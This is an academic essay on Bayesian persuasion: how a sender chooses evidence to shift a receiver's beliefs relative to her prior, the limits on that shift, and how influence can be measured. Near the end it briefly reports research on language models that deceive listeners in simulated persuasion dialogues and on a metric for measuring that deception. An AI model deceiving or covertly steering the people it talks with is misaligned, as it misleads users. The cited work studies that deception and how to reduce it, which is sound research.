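# The prior as a baseline for measuring influence on beliefs in Bayesian persuasion

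## What is Bayesian persuasion, and what does the prior do in it?

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of influence through evidence. One party, the sender, wants another, the receiver, to take some action. He chooses beforehand what evidence will exist, such as which tests to run, which witnesses to question, or how coarse a grading scale to use. He cannot pay or threaten her, and he cannot misreport the results. She knows what he wants and what he chose, and she reasons correctly from the results. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, gave the model its present form and showed that the sender can often still benefit from choosing the evidence.

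The receiver starts with a belief, called her prior, which determines what she would do if the sender showed her nothing. Economists who use the model measure the sender's gain relative to that outcome.

### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

Bayesians treat belief as a matter of degree and hold that degrees of belief should behave like probabilities. A person can be 80 percent confident of something, for example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, when evidence arrives she should set her degree of belief in every possibility it rules out to zero, then scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to one. Her degrees of belief before this update are her prior, and those after it are her posterior. Both terms are relative to a particular piece of evidence, so the posterior from one investigation is the prior for the next.

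Bayes' rule is the formula for the change, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a judge who thinks guilt 30 percent likely gives it odds of 3 to 7. The rule is then a multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

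The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a fibre turns up twice as often when the defendant is guilty as when he is innocent. Finding it moves the judge's odds of guilt from 3:7 to 6:7, a probability of about 46 percent. The evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 7/3 to bring her to even odds. Evidence that is equally likely whether he is guilty or innocent has a ratio of one and does not change her odds.

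Bayes' rule separates the receiver's prior odds from the likelihood ratio, which is what the evidence adds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) points out, people who disagree about how probable a hypothesis is can still agree on how strongly it predicts a given result. A sender in Bayesian persuasion controls the likelihood ratios but not the prior.

### The model

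The unknown fact that matters to the decision is the state, which economists write ω. The sender and the receiver hold the same prior over the possible states, μ₀, and it gives each of them some positive probability. The sender chooses a signal, which in this literature means a whole procedure for generating evidence: a rule π that fixes how likely each message s is in each state. A medical test is a signal in this sense, with its rates of true and false positives. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, sets out the order of events:

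1. The sender chooses a signal.
2. The receiver observes which signal he chose.
3. Chance settles the state, with the probabilities in the prior.
4. Chance settles the message, with the probabilities that the signal gives for that state.
5. The receiver sees the message and updates by Bayes' rule.
6. She takes the action that is best for her on her posterior.

The most important assumption is commitment, which means that the sender fixes the signal in advance and cannot depart from it, whatever the result. Older models of communication gave the sender less power to commit. In some, the sender could send any message, and the receiver had to work out how informative it was. In Bayesian persuasion, the signal fixed in advance determines what each message means.

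Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the assumption is strong and give examples where it roughly holds. Medical researchers must register a trial before enrolling patients if they want a major journal to consider it. A school announces its grading policy before it issues grades. An American prosecutor must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*, and will volunteer the rest because it helps the prosecution. They also prove that the outcomes stay the same if the sender may withhold some findings, provided that the receiver can verify whatever the sender reports.

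Two other worries matter less. One is that the sender may not know the state. As *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) observes, a prosecutor may never learn whether the defendant is guilty, but he can still set up an investigation whose results depend on the answer. The other is that no real investigation uncovers the whole truth. The modeller can redefine the state as the result of the most informative investigation available, and the prior then becomes a belief about that result.

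### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard example is a criminal trial. A defendant is either guilty or innocent, and the prosecutor and the judge both put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and by assumption she convicts, as the prosecutor prefers.) The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

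If he investigates nothing, the judge stays at 0.3 and always acquits. If he runs an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts exactly the guilty, 30 percent of defendants. His best choice lies between these. It returns the message "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones; the other 4/7 of the innocent get the message "innocent". Over a hundred defendants the numbers come out like this:

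| | Message "guilty" | Message "innocent" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When the judge sees "guilty", the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 3/7, or 7/3. This moves her prior odds of guilt from 3:7 to even, which is just enough for her to convict. When she sees "innocent", she is certain of innocence and acquits. So she convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that 70 percent are innocent. She is not deceived, because she knows that half of the people she convicts are innocent. No other verdict would do better on the evidence she has.

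The prosecutor cannot get more than 60 percent of defendants convicted. Only the verdict matters to him, so he can merge all messages that lead to conviction into one. If that message covers a share *a* of the guilty and a share *b* of the innocent, the judge convicts on it only if it covers at least as many guilty people as innocent ones, that is, if 0.3*a* ≥ 0.7*b*. The conviction rate, 0.3*a* + 0.7*b*, is therefore at most 0.6*a*, and *a* is at most 1. Only *a* = 1 and *b* = 3/7 reach the limit. The tie-breaking rule has little effect on this result. If the judge acquitted at exactly even odds, the prosecutor could cover slightly fewer of the innocent and still come as close to 60 percent as he likes.

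The judge gains nothing from the investigation. Out of 100 defendants, she convicts all 30 who are guilty and acquits 40 of the 70 who are innocent, so she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases. She would also have been right in 70 cases if she had ignored the investigation and acquitted everyone. Her 30 errors would then have been guilty people acquitted rather than innocent people convicted, but she considers the two equally bad.

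Bergemann and Morris rework the courtroom example as an investment decision. A firm thinks good and bad conditions are equally likely. Investing pays *x* in good conditions, with *x* between 0 and 1, and loses 1 in bad ones; staying out pays nothing. A government wants the firm to invest in either case. Without further information, the firm stays out because the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. The government's best rule is to recommend investment always in good conditions and with probability *x* in bad ones. With *x* at 0.55, the firm goes from never investing to investing 77.5 percent of the time. A prior of one half keeps the firm from investing, though it would have been enough to convict in the courtroom, because the receiver's default action depends on her stakes as well as her prior.

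### Bayes plausibility

The prosecutor's investigation sometimes raises the judge's belief to 0.5 and sometimes lowers it to 0. Weighted by how often each happens, these average to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. The same holds for every signal. If τ(μ) is the probability that the receiver ends up with posterior μ, then

Σ μ τ(μ) = μ₀

where the sum runs over all the posteriors that can occur. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors that meets this condition Bayes plausible.

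The proof uses Bayes' rule. The posterior probability of state ω after message *s*, multiplied by the overall probability of *s*, equals π(s | ω) μ₀(ω), the probability that the state is ω and the message is *s*. For any given state, the π terms sum to one across all messages, so adding up these products gives the prior, μ₀(ω). The prosecutor therefore cannot design an investigation that sometimes makes the judge more confident of guilt but never makes her less confident.

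The converse is less obvious and more useful. Any Bayes-plausible set of posteriors, however the sender would like to arrange it, comes from some signal, and there is a recipe for finding it. Assign one message to each posterior μₛ that the sender wants to produce, and in state ω send that message with probability

π(s | ω) = μₛ(ω) τ(μₛ) / μ₀(ω)

For each state ω, these probabilities sum to one across messages because Bayes plausibility makes the numerators add up to μ₀(ω). Applying Bayes' rule to them gives back μₛ. For the prosecutor's message "guilty", the formula gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 when the defendant is guilty and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 when the defendant is innocent, which matches the investigation described above.

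The recipe also works for targets that would do the prosecutor little good. Suppose he wanted the judge to end up at either 0.9 or 0.1. The high posterior must then occur a quarter of the time for the average to be 0.3. The recipe yields a test that comes back positive for 75 percent of the guilty and for 1 in 28 of the innocent. This test is fairly accurate, but it wins him convictions in only 25 percent of cases, fewer than he would get by revealing the truth. A posterior of 0.9 is higher than he needs, because the judge already convicts at 0.5.

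Together the two results greatly simplify the sender's problem. He can choose directly among distributions of posteriors, without considering tests or witnesses, and the receiver's rationality requires only that the posteriors average to the prior.

### The concave closure

We can use a graph to find the best distribution for the sender. The horizontal axis shows the receiver's belief, and the vertical axis shows the sender's expected payoff at that belief, given the action the receiver would then choose. This payoff function is written *v̂*. For the prosecutor, it is a step function, equal to zero when the probability of guilt is below 0.5 and one when it is 0.5 or higher.

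A signal with two messages picks out two points on this graph, one on each side of the prior. The sender's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining these points, because Bayes plausibility fixes the weights on them. Revealing the truth joins the point at belief 0 to the point at belief 1, and this line has a height of 0.3 at the prior of 0.3. The best investigation joins the point at belief 0 to the top of the step at belief 0.5. This line is steeper and has a height of 0.6 at the prior.

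If the sender does this for every possible prior, the greatest heights he can reach form the concave closure of *v̂*, which economists write as *V*. This is the smallest concave function (one that never curves upwards) that is never below *v̂*. For the prosecutor, *V*(μ) is 2μ up to μ = 0.5 and 1 after that. The sender's best payoff is *V*(μ₀), the height of the closure at the prior.

Dworczak and Kolotilin (2019), in *The Persuasion Duality*, derive the same value by finding the straight line that is lowest at the prior among all those that never fall below the payoff function. In the courtroom example, that line is 2μ, and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6. They also interpret the states as resources, the prior as the sender's stock of them, and the line as setting their prices. In the prosecutor's case, the price of innocence is 0 and the price of guilt is 2. Raising the judge's prior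 probability of guilt by one percentage point would therefore gain him two percentage points of convictions, as long as the prior stays below one half.

The sender should disclose everything if *v̂* is convex (curves upwards throughout), because spreading the receiver's beliefs as widely as possible then gives him the highest expected payoff. If *v̂* curves downwards throughout, any spread lowers his expected payoff, so he should leave her at her prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate both cases with a lobbyist who can fund a study for a politician. She wants to set the socially best policy, whose level ω is unknown. His ideal policy is αω + (1 − α)ω\*, a compromise between the best policy and an extreme level ω\* that his clients favour. When α is above one half, his payoff is convex in her beliefs and he funds a fully revealing study. When it is below one half, he funds none. His choice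 doesn't depend on how extreme ω\* is, because its effect on his average payoff is the same whatever study he funds.

### Where the model came from

The geometry predates the Bayesian persuasion model. Kamenica traces it to 1966 to 1968, when the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired game theorists including Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns. One concern was that American conduct in a series of arms talks might reveal facts about the American arsenal. Aumann and Maschler studied two players who repeatedly play the same zero-sum game when only one of them knows which game it is. The informed player's early moves hardly affect his long-run average payoff, so they matter only for what they reveal, and his problem has the same form as the sender's. Aumann and Maschler solved it with the concave closure, a technique they called "concavification". For about forty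 years, it was used mostly in the study of repeated games. The wider field is now called "information design", a term that Bergemann and Morris take from the economist Ina Taneva. It includes problems in which a designer informs many players at once, and Bayesian persuasion is the case with a single receiver who has no information of her own.

### The prior as a baseline

If the sender picks a signal whose messages each have the same probability in every state, every likelihood ratio is one and the receiver's posterior equals her prior. She then takes what Kamenica and Gentzkow call the default action. The prior is a baseline because it is the belief she holds, and acts on, when the sender reveals nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow define the sender's gain from a signal as his expected payoff under that signal minus his expected payoff when the receiver gets no information. In the notation above,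 the most he can gain is *V*(μ₀) − *v̂*(μ₀), which for the prosecutor is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6.

Measured influence can differ greatly depending on whether we look at belief or behaviour. The judge's average belief must be 0.3 with or without the investigation, but the investigation raises her conviction rate from 0 to 60 percent. Influence measured by behaviour can also fall from near its maximum to zero after a tiny change in the prior. With a prior of 0.49, the judge acquits by default and the prosecutor can raise the conviction rate from 0 to 98 percent, but with a prior of 0.5 she convicts everyone by default, so he has nothing to gain.

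The prior can serve as a baseline even if it is inaccurate. In the courtroom example, it matches the true share of guilty defendants because the example is built that way, but Bayes' rule does not require this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many Bayesians accept any prior that is internally coherent. A receiver may therefore start with a badly wrong belief, and a sender may move her away from it by telling her the truth. A further difficulty is that two real people may not share a prior.

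The baseline also depends on timing. The prosecutor chooses his investigation before he has learned anything about this defendant that the judge does not know, so she learns nothing from the choice itself. If he investigates nothing, her belief stays at exactly 0.3. If he had known the truth first, she might reasonably have suspected that he investigated nothing because he expected bad results, and her belief would then have fallen below her prior.

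## How far can a sender move a Bayesian from the prior?

Bayes plausibility fixes the average of the receiver's posteriors, which limits how often extreme posteriors can occur. If a belief that starts at 0.3 rose to 0.9 half the time, the other posteriors would have to be negative to keep the average at 0.3. This gives a limit on how often a sender can raise a belief to a given level, and a stricter limit for cases where the belief is false. Bayes plausibility also implies that the receiver never expects to lose by listening.

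### Raising a belief

Let *p* be the receiver's prior probability for some claim, and let *q* be a higher level that the sender wants her to reach. Suppose she ends up at *q* or higher with probability *r*. Those posteriors contribute at least *r* × *q* to the average, and the rest contribute at least zero. The average is *p*, so *rq* ≤ *p*, and therefore

probability of reaching *q* or higher ≤ *p*/*q*

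This is an instance of Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be far above its average. For the prosecutor, the limit is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which is exactly the conviction rate he achieves.

To reach the limit, a sender must produce only two posteriors, *q* and zero. Because the posteriors must average to the prior, going above *q* or leaving any doubt after a bad result reduces how often he can bring the receiver to at least *q*. The prosecutor's investigation produces only these two posteriors, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that optimal signals in general have similar properties. A receiver who takes the action the sender likes least is certain that it is right, and one who remains uncertain is indifferent between two actions, apart from some special cases.

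Full disclosure would make the receiver certain with probability *p*, and no signal can bring her to belief *q* more than 1/*q* times as often. The prosecutor doubles his conviction rate from 30 to 60 percent, but if the judge convicted only at 0.9, his best investigation would raise it to just 33.3 percent. Small shifts are much easier, since a sender can move a belief from 0.5 to 0.51 up to 98 percent of the time. The limit therefore gives little protection to a receiver who is already close to changing her mind.

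### Raising a false belief

When the receiver's posterior is *q* or higher, the claim is false at most 1 − *q* of the time. Such posteriors occur with probability at most *p*/*q*. The probability that she gets that high and the claim is false is therefore at most (1 − *q*)*p*/*q*. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the probability that the claim is false, gives

probability of reaching *q* or higher when the claim is false ≤ [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *q*)/*q*]

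The right-hand side is the prior odds divided by the target odds. In the courtroom example, the prior odds of guilt are 3/7 and the target odds are 1, so the limit is 3/7. The prosecutor's investigation incriminates 3/7 of innocent defendants, so it reaches this limit too.

If a receiver gives a claim a probability of 0.1 and a sender wants to raise it to 0.9, he can succeed at most 11.1 percent of the time overall, and at most 1.2 percent of the time when the claim is false. Out of 900 such claims, 90 would be true. The best signal endorses all 90 true claims and 10 of the 810 false ones (1.2 percent). The sender then endorses 100 of the 900 claims (11.1 percent), and 90 of those 100 are true, as the target requires.

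The same formula covers a sender who wants to spread doubt about something true, because lowering someone's belief in a claim raises their belief in its negation. Suppose a product is harmful and a politician is 90 percent sure that it is. A manufacturer who wants to bring her down to 50 percent must raise her belief in the false claim that it is harmless from 10 to 50 percent. He can do this with a probability of at most 1/9.

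### A conversation of any length

A speaker can't exceed the limit for a single message by adding evidence until the listener is convinced and then stopping, if the listener is a Bayesian who knows the speaker is doing this.

When a claim is false, its odds do not rise on average. Each new message multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. Suppose a message has probability *a* if the claim is true and *b* if it is false. Its likelihood ratio is *a*/*b*, so when the claim is false, it contributes *b* × (*a*/*b*) = *a* to the average ratio. These contributions sum to at most one over all messages. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives this proof for a statistical test and concludes that the odds are a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The probabilities of each message can depend on everything said before, so the result holds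 even if the speaker adapts each message to the earlier ones.

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of such a quantity ever reaching a level *u* is at most its starting value divided by *u*, a result known as Ville's inequality. A listener who starts at 0.5 has odds of 1, and 99 percent confidence means odds of 99. If her model of the speaker is right, the chance that she ever reaches 99 percent confidence in a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, however long the conversation lasts.

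*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) derives a bound of this kind from Markov's inequality. If we treat the conversation as ending when the odds reach 99 or after *n* messages, whichever comes first, the final odds still average at most 1. If they are 99 or more with probability *r*, their average is at least 99*r*, so *r* is at most 1/99. This holds however large *n* is.

Statisticians use the result to monitor experiments while they run. In an A/B test, for example, a company compares two versions of a web page and wants to stop as soon as one looks better. Many conventional tests produce too many false alarms when they are checked repeatedly. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) explains that a company can check the Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio averaged over the possible sizes of the effect, after every observation without this problem. The prior over those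 sizes must be proper, meaning that its probabilities sum to one.

The true risk is often lower than Ville's bound. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) attributes part of the gap to overshoot, which happens when the odds jump past the target. Suppose the speaker runs tests that are right two times in three, whether or not the claim is true, and reports every result. A favourable result doubles the listener's odds and an unfavourable one halves them. If the odds start even, a lead of six favourable results raises them only to 64, which is short of the target, so the speaker needs a lead of seven, which raises them to 128. If the claim is false, the chance of ever reaching that lead is 1 in 128. If the speaker can run only seven tests, all seven must be wrong, and the chance falls to 1 in 2,187.

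A sender who cannot commit to a rule in advance does no better than one who can. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game between the same two parties.

### Why free information does not hurt a Bayesian

The limits so far concern belief. To find out whether persuasion can leave the receiver worse off, we need her payoffs. Let u(a, ω) be her payoff from action a in state ω, and let W(μ) be the highest expected payoff she can get when her belief is μ. Call her default action a₀. If a signal produces each posterior μ with probability τ(μ), then

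Σ τ(μ) W(μ) ≥ Σ τ(μ) E_μ[u(a₀, ω)] = E_μ₀[u(a₀, ω)] = W(μ₀)

The left side is her expected payoff when she sees the message before acting. It is at least as large as the next sum because she can still take a₀ after any message. The first equality holds because the expected payoff of a fixed action is linear in her belief and, by Bayes plausibility, her posteriors average to the prior. The last equality holds because a₀ is her best action at the prior. She gains strictly if some message makes another action better than a₀.

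The statistician I. J. Good published this result in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note and that Hosiasson had published a forerunner of the argument in 1931. All three wanted to explain why a rational person should collect evidence that costs nothing.

The condition that information costs nothing excludes some real cases. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion clearly false and examines the assumptions behind the proof. One is that learning the answer does not directly change the decision-maker's payoffs. This fails when a reader hears the ending of a detective novel and enjoys it less, whatever she then decides to do. Another is that learning the answer does not change the facts the decision is about. Bayesian persuasion builds in both assumptions,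 because the sender cannot change the receiver's payoffs and the state does not depend on what the receiver learns.

The theorem guarantees only that the receiver will not lose on average. The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation, and Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same for consumers in a model of a firm that lets them try its product. The firm does best with a trial that shows some consumers that the product is not for them and leaves the rest just willing to buy, so consumers end up no better off, on average, than if they had stayed away. Similarly, a car salesman might admit that certain drivers should not buy a given model and so become more credible to everyone else.

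The theorem also does not rule out harm to other people. Without the investigation, the judge would have acquitted every innocent person she now convicts, yet the investigation does not lower her expected payoff.

In the standard model, persuasion cannot harm a receiver on average, so if it does, one of the model's assumptions must fail. Kamenica and Gentzkow say that systematic harm to receivers would suggest limited rationality. They reason similarly about industry-funded research, which often seems to favour the industry more than independent studies do. In their lobbying example, the lobbyist funds either a fully revealing study or none. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if slanted studies do benefit lobbyists, the intended audience may not be fully rational, the lobbyist may be able to distort the results afterwards, or the payoffs may differ from those in the example.

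### Blackwell's ordering

The no-harm result compares a signal with no signal at all, and David Blackwell's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends the comparison to pairs of signals. One signal is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense if we can reproduce the second by randomly scrambling the first signal's messages without looking at the state. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when every Bayesian, whatever her prior and her payoffs, does at least as well with the first signal as with the second. The no-harm result is a special case, because scrambling any signal thoroughly enough turns it into noise.

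The prosecutor could get the same result as his investigation by taking a perfectly accurate report and changing "innocent" to "guilty" at random in 3/7 of the cases where it says "innocent". The judge then reaches 30 fewer correct verdicts in every 100 than under full disclosure.

Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of signals unranked, so it cannot always be used to decide which of two persuaders informs people better. For example, the judge prefers an investigation that proves the guilt of half the guilty and reveals nothing else over the prosecutor's investigation, because it gives her 85 correct verdicts in 100 instead of 70. A parole board that must not release a guilty person prefers the prosecutor's investigation, because it clears 40 people in 100 for certain and the other clears none.

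### What the limits depend on

These results depend on up to three assumptions: the prior matches how often the claim is true, the receiver understands the signal correctly, and the receiver updates by Bayes' rule. The table shows the courtroom example with one assumption changed at a time. The last column gives the number of correct verdicts if the judge ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone.

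| Case | Convictions per 100 defendants | Share of the innocent convicted | Correct verdicts per 100 | Correct verdicts if she acquits everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three hold | 60 | 43% | 70 | 70 |
| Her prior is 0.3, but 60% are guilty | 77 | 43% | 83 | 40 |
| Her prior is 0.3, but 10% are guilty | 49 | 43% | 61 | 90 |
| The investigation always returns "guilty", and she thinks it is the original one | 100 | 100% | 30 | 70 |
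| She moves twice as far from her prior as the evidence warrants | 75 | 64% | 55 | 70 |

The *p*/*q* limit can fail when the judge's prior is wrong. If 60 percent of defendants are guilty, she reaches even odds 77 percent of the time, although the limit calculated from her prior is 60 percent. The evidence can also leave her worse off, as it does when only 10 percent are guilty. She still expects no loss under her own prior, and Good's theorem guarantees only that.

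The limit on false belief still holds, because it depends only on the judge's prior odds and on how the signal behaves when the defendant is innocent. The limit is exact if the claim can be false in only one way. If it can be false in several ways, the limit is an average over them, weighted by her prior. Suppose the judge assigns probability 0.01 to the police having framed the defendant. An investigation could incriminate every framed defendant and still stay within the overall limit of 3/7. If framing is in fact common, the true share of innocent people she convicts can then be much higher. The same distinction appears in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, where the bound on false alarms holds outright but the bound on missed effects is an average over the prior.

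None of these limits, including the one for long conversations, holds when the listener misunderstands the signal. Suppose the earlier speaker, whose tests are right two times in three, reports only the favourable results, and the listener thinks he reports them all. Each report doubles her odds, so seven reports take her past 99 percent. If the claim is false, he needs 21 tests on average to get seven favourable results. A listener who knew his method would not change her belief, because he would eventually get seven favourable results whether or not the claim was true.

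If she doesn't update by Bayes' rule, her posteriors need not average to her prior, and again all the guarantees can fail. The overreacting judge in the last row moves to 0.5 on evidence that should take her only to 0.4, so the prosecutor can incriminate more of the innocent. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, explains that the harm depends on whether someone overreacts or underreacts. For someone who overreacts, there is always some decision in which information leaves her worse off than no information, and the possible loss has no upper bound. Someone who underreacts never does worse with information than without it, but she can do worse with a more informative signal than with a less informative one.

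The guarantee from Blackwell's ordering also requires her to choose the best action for her belief. If she doesn't, better data can push her towards beliefs at which she makes mistakes, according to *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026). Averaging over many people with different decision rules can sometimes restore the guarantee for the group, even when it fails for each person.

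## How is distance from the prior turned into a number?

Bayes plausibility makes the difference between the receiver's posterior and her prior average to zero over all the messages she might get, whatever the signal, so this average can't measure influence. The prosecutor's best investigation, for example, raises the judge's belief in guilt by 0.2 in 60 cases out of 100 and lowers it by 0.3 in the other 40, so the shifts cancel. A useful measure must be based on either the size of the shifts, regardless of direction, or what the receiver does.

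### Measuring belief and behaviour

Let *p* be the receiver's prior probability for a claim and *q* her posterior after a message. Three measures of the change in her belief are common. Each is an average over the messages, weighted by how often they occur:

- The expected absolute shift is the average of |*q* − *p*|.
- The expected squared shift is the average of (*q* − *p*)², which gives extra weight to large shifts.
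- The expected Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of *q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). Its unit is the bit, the amount a person learns from the result of a fair coin toss.

The expected Kullback–Leibler divergence is easier to calculate using entropy. The entropy of a belief *p*, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), measures uncertainty, from zero for someone who is certain to one bit for someone at 50 percent. The expected divergence equals the expected fall in entropy, which information theorists call the mutual information between the state and the message. The judge starts with an entropy of 0.88 bits. The message "guilty", sent 60 percent of the time, leaves her with 1 bit, and "innocent" leaves her with none. Her entropy after the message therefore averages 0.6 bits, so the investigation reduces it by 0.28 bits on average.

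Statisticians used this measure long before economists studied persuasion. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) credits Dennis Lindley with using mutual information to measure how informative an experiment is, and Morris DeGroot with extending the idea to other ways of scoring errors. A recent benchmark, *CruxBench* (2026), uses the measure to rate "cruxes", smaller questions whose answers bear on a larger one. It notes that the figure for a single crux can't be calculated from what happened, because the formula needs the posterior after each possible answer and only one answer comes true.

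Someone studying persuasion has the same difficulty, because each conversation produces one posterior. If they average over many people with the same prior, either the divergence or the fall in entropy gives the right answer. For a single message, however, the two can differ. "Guilty" raises the judge's entropy from 0.88 to 1 bit, so the fall in entropy is −0.12 bits, even though the message moved her belief by 0.2. The divergence for that message is 0.13 bits, and a divergence is never negative.

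The behavioural alternative is to measure the change in the probability that the receiver takes the sender's preferred action. For the prosecutor, this is the rise in the conviction rate. The table compares the measures in the courtroom example.

| | No investigation | Prosecutor's best investigation | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected absolute shift | 0 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Expected squared shift | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
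| Expected Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Convictions | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| Correct verdicts | 70% | 70% | 100% |

All three belief measures rank full disclosure as the greatest influence. The conviction rate puts the prosecutor's self-serving investigation first.

The three belief measures would rank full disclosure first in any other example too, because all of them are convex in the posterior. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is optimal for a sender with such a payoff, so a sender who wanted only to move the receiver as far as possible from her prior would disclose everything.

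Distance from the prior therefore does not distinguish informing someone from steering her. Steering can be very effective with almost no distance. When the judge's prior is 0.49, the investigation that raises the conviction rate from 0 to 98 percent gives her only 0.02 bits of information. Full disclosure would give her almost one bit and lead to convictions in 49 percent of cases.

Measuring whether people move towards the sender's position does not solve the problem. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) proposes a "belief shift" measure of how far users move towards or away from an AI system's stance. Unlike a yes-or-no measure, it captures changes in confidence among people who don't change sides. But an honest adviser whose stance depends on the evidence will also move people towards that stance. If we treat each message in the courtroom as the sender's stance, the judge always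 moves towards it, so her average shift towards the stance equals her average absolute shift, which is 0.24 for the slanted investigation and 0.42 for one that reveals the truth.

### Why the belief measures disagree

The belief measures can also differ in how they compare steps of the same length. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 and moving from 0.01 to 0.11 are both absolute shifts of 0.1 and squared shifts of 0.01. In bits, the first is 0.03 and the second is 0.24, eight times as much. The evidence required differs by a similar factor, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the first step and about 12 for the second.

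The three measures can also rank whole investigations differently. An investigation that proves the guilt of half the guilty and reveals nothing else has an expected absolute shift of 0.21, less than the 0.24 of the prosecutor's preferred investigation. But its expected squared shift is larger (0.086 against 0.06), and so is its information (0.31 bits against 0.28). The measures can disagree only about signals that Blackwell's ordering leaves unranked, because a signal that is more informative in Blackwell's sense never scores lower on any of them.

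Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, offer a way to decide which measures make sense. They start from the value of a piece of news to someone who has to act. This is the expected payoff of the action she chooses after the news minus that of the action she would have chosen before it, both calculated using her new belief. News that moves the judge from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth a lot to her, because she switches from acquitting to convicting and now thinks conviction is much more likely to be right. News that moves her from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing to her, since she would have convicted anyway.

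Frankel and Kamenica call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it has three properties:

- **Null-information:** news that leaves the belief unchanged scores zero.
- **Positivity:** no news scores below zero.
- **Order-invariance:** if a person receives two signals one after the other, the expected total does not depend on which comes first.

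The squared shift and the Kullback–Leibler divergence pass, but the absolute shift fails because its total depends on the order in which information arrives. Suppose the judge sees the prosecutor's investigation and then learns the truth. The investigation moves her belief by 0.24 on average. In the 60 percent of cases where it leaves her belief at 0.5, the truth then moves it by another 0.5, which adds 0.30 to the average for a total of 0.54. If she learns the truth first, she ends up with the same knowledge, but the total is only 0.42 on average because the investigation then adds nothing.

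The extra 0.12 comes from innocent defendants whom the investigation first incriminates. The judge's belief about them rises by 0.2 and then falls by 0.5, when it could have fallen directly by 0.3. Squaring the distances also gives a larger total for these defendants, but it gives an equally smaller total for the guilty, because steps of 0.2 and 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than one step of 0.7. The two effects cancel, so the overall total is 0.21 in either order.

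The absolute shift is not a valid measure of information because it is a metric, a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and Frankel and Kamenica prove that no metric on beliefs is valid. If a buyer pays for information by the absolute shift, a seller who knows the truth earns more by releasing a partial report first and the rest later. Frankel and Kamenica show that a payment rule never rewards this kind of delay if and only if it is a valid measure of information.

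Many measures are valid. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) restates the result that every concave measure of uncertainty that is zero at certainty has a corresponding valid measure of information. Each measure values information for a different decision problem. The squared shift is the value of news to a forecaster whose penalty is the squared error of her forecast (the Brier score). The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the value of news to a forecaster whose penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened.

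When there are only two states, Frankel and Kamenica describe every valid measure in terms of many people who each choose between two actions and switch at some cutoff probability. Each measure is a weighted total of what the news is worth to these people. The squared shift weights all cutoffs equally. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a cutoff *c* the weight 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), so a decision with a 1 percent cutoff counts about 25 times as much as one with a 50 percent cutoff. This is why the step from 0.01 to 0.11 scores so highly in bits. The divergence suits someone who worries about unlikely disasters and would take very different precautions against an 11 percent risk than against a 1 percent risk.

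The judge convicts if she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor's investigation gives her 0.28 bits of information, but it contains none if we measure information by how much it improves her decisions.

The change in the conviction rate is not a valid measure because it can be negative, as when evidence leads a judge who would have convicted to acquit. It reflects what the prosecutor wants, whereas every valid measure is the value of news to the person who receives it. So requiring validity rules out some bad measures of information, but it cannot turn any measure of information into a measure of steering.

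### Adding the truth

One possible fix is to measure whether the listener ends up closer to the truth. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, tried this on simulated conversations between language models, such as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house. They object that a measure of the shift from prior to posterior treats a listener who learns something true like one who has been misled. Their measure, belief misalignment, is the change in the listener's distance from the truth from the start to the end of the conversation, divided by the number of messages the speaker sent. A positive score means that she ended up further from the truth.

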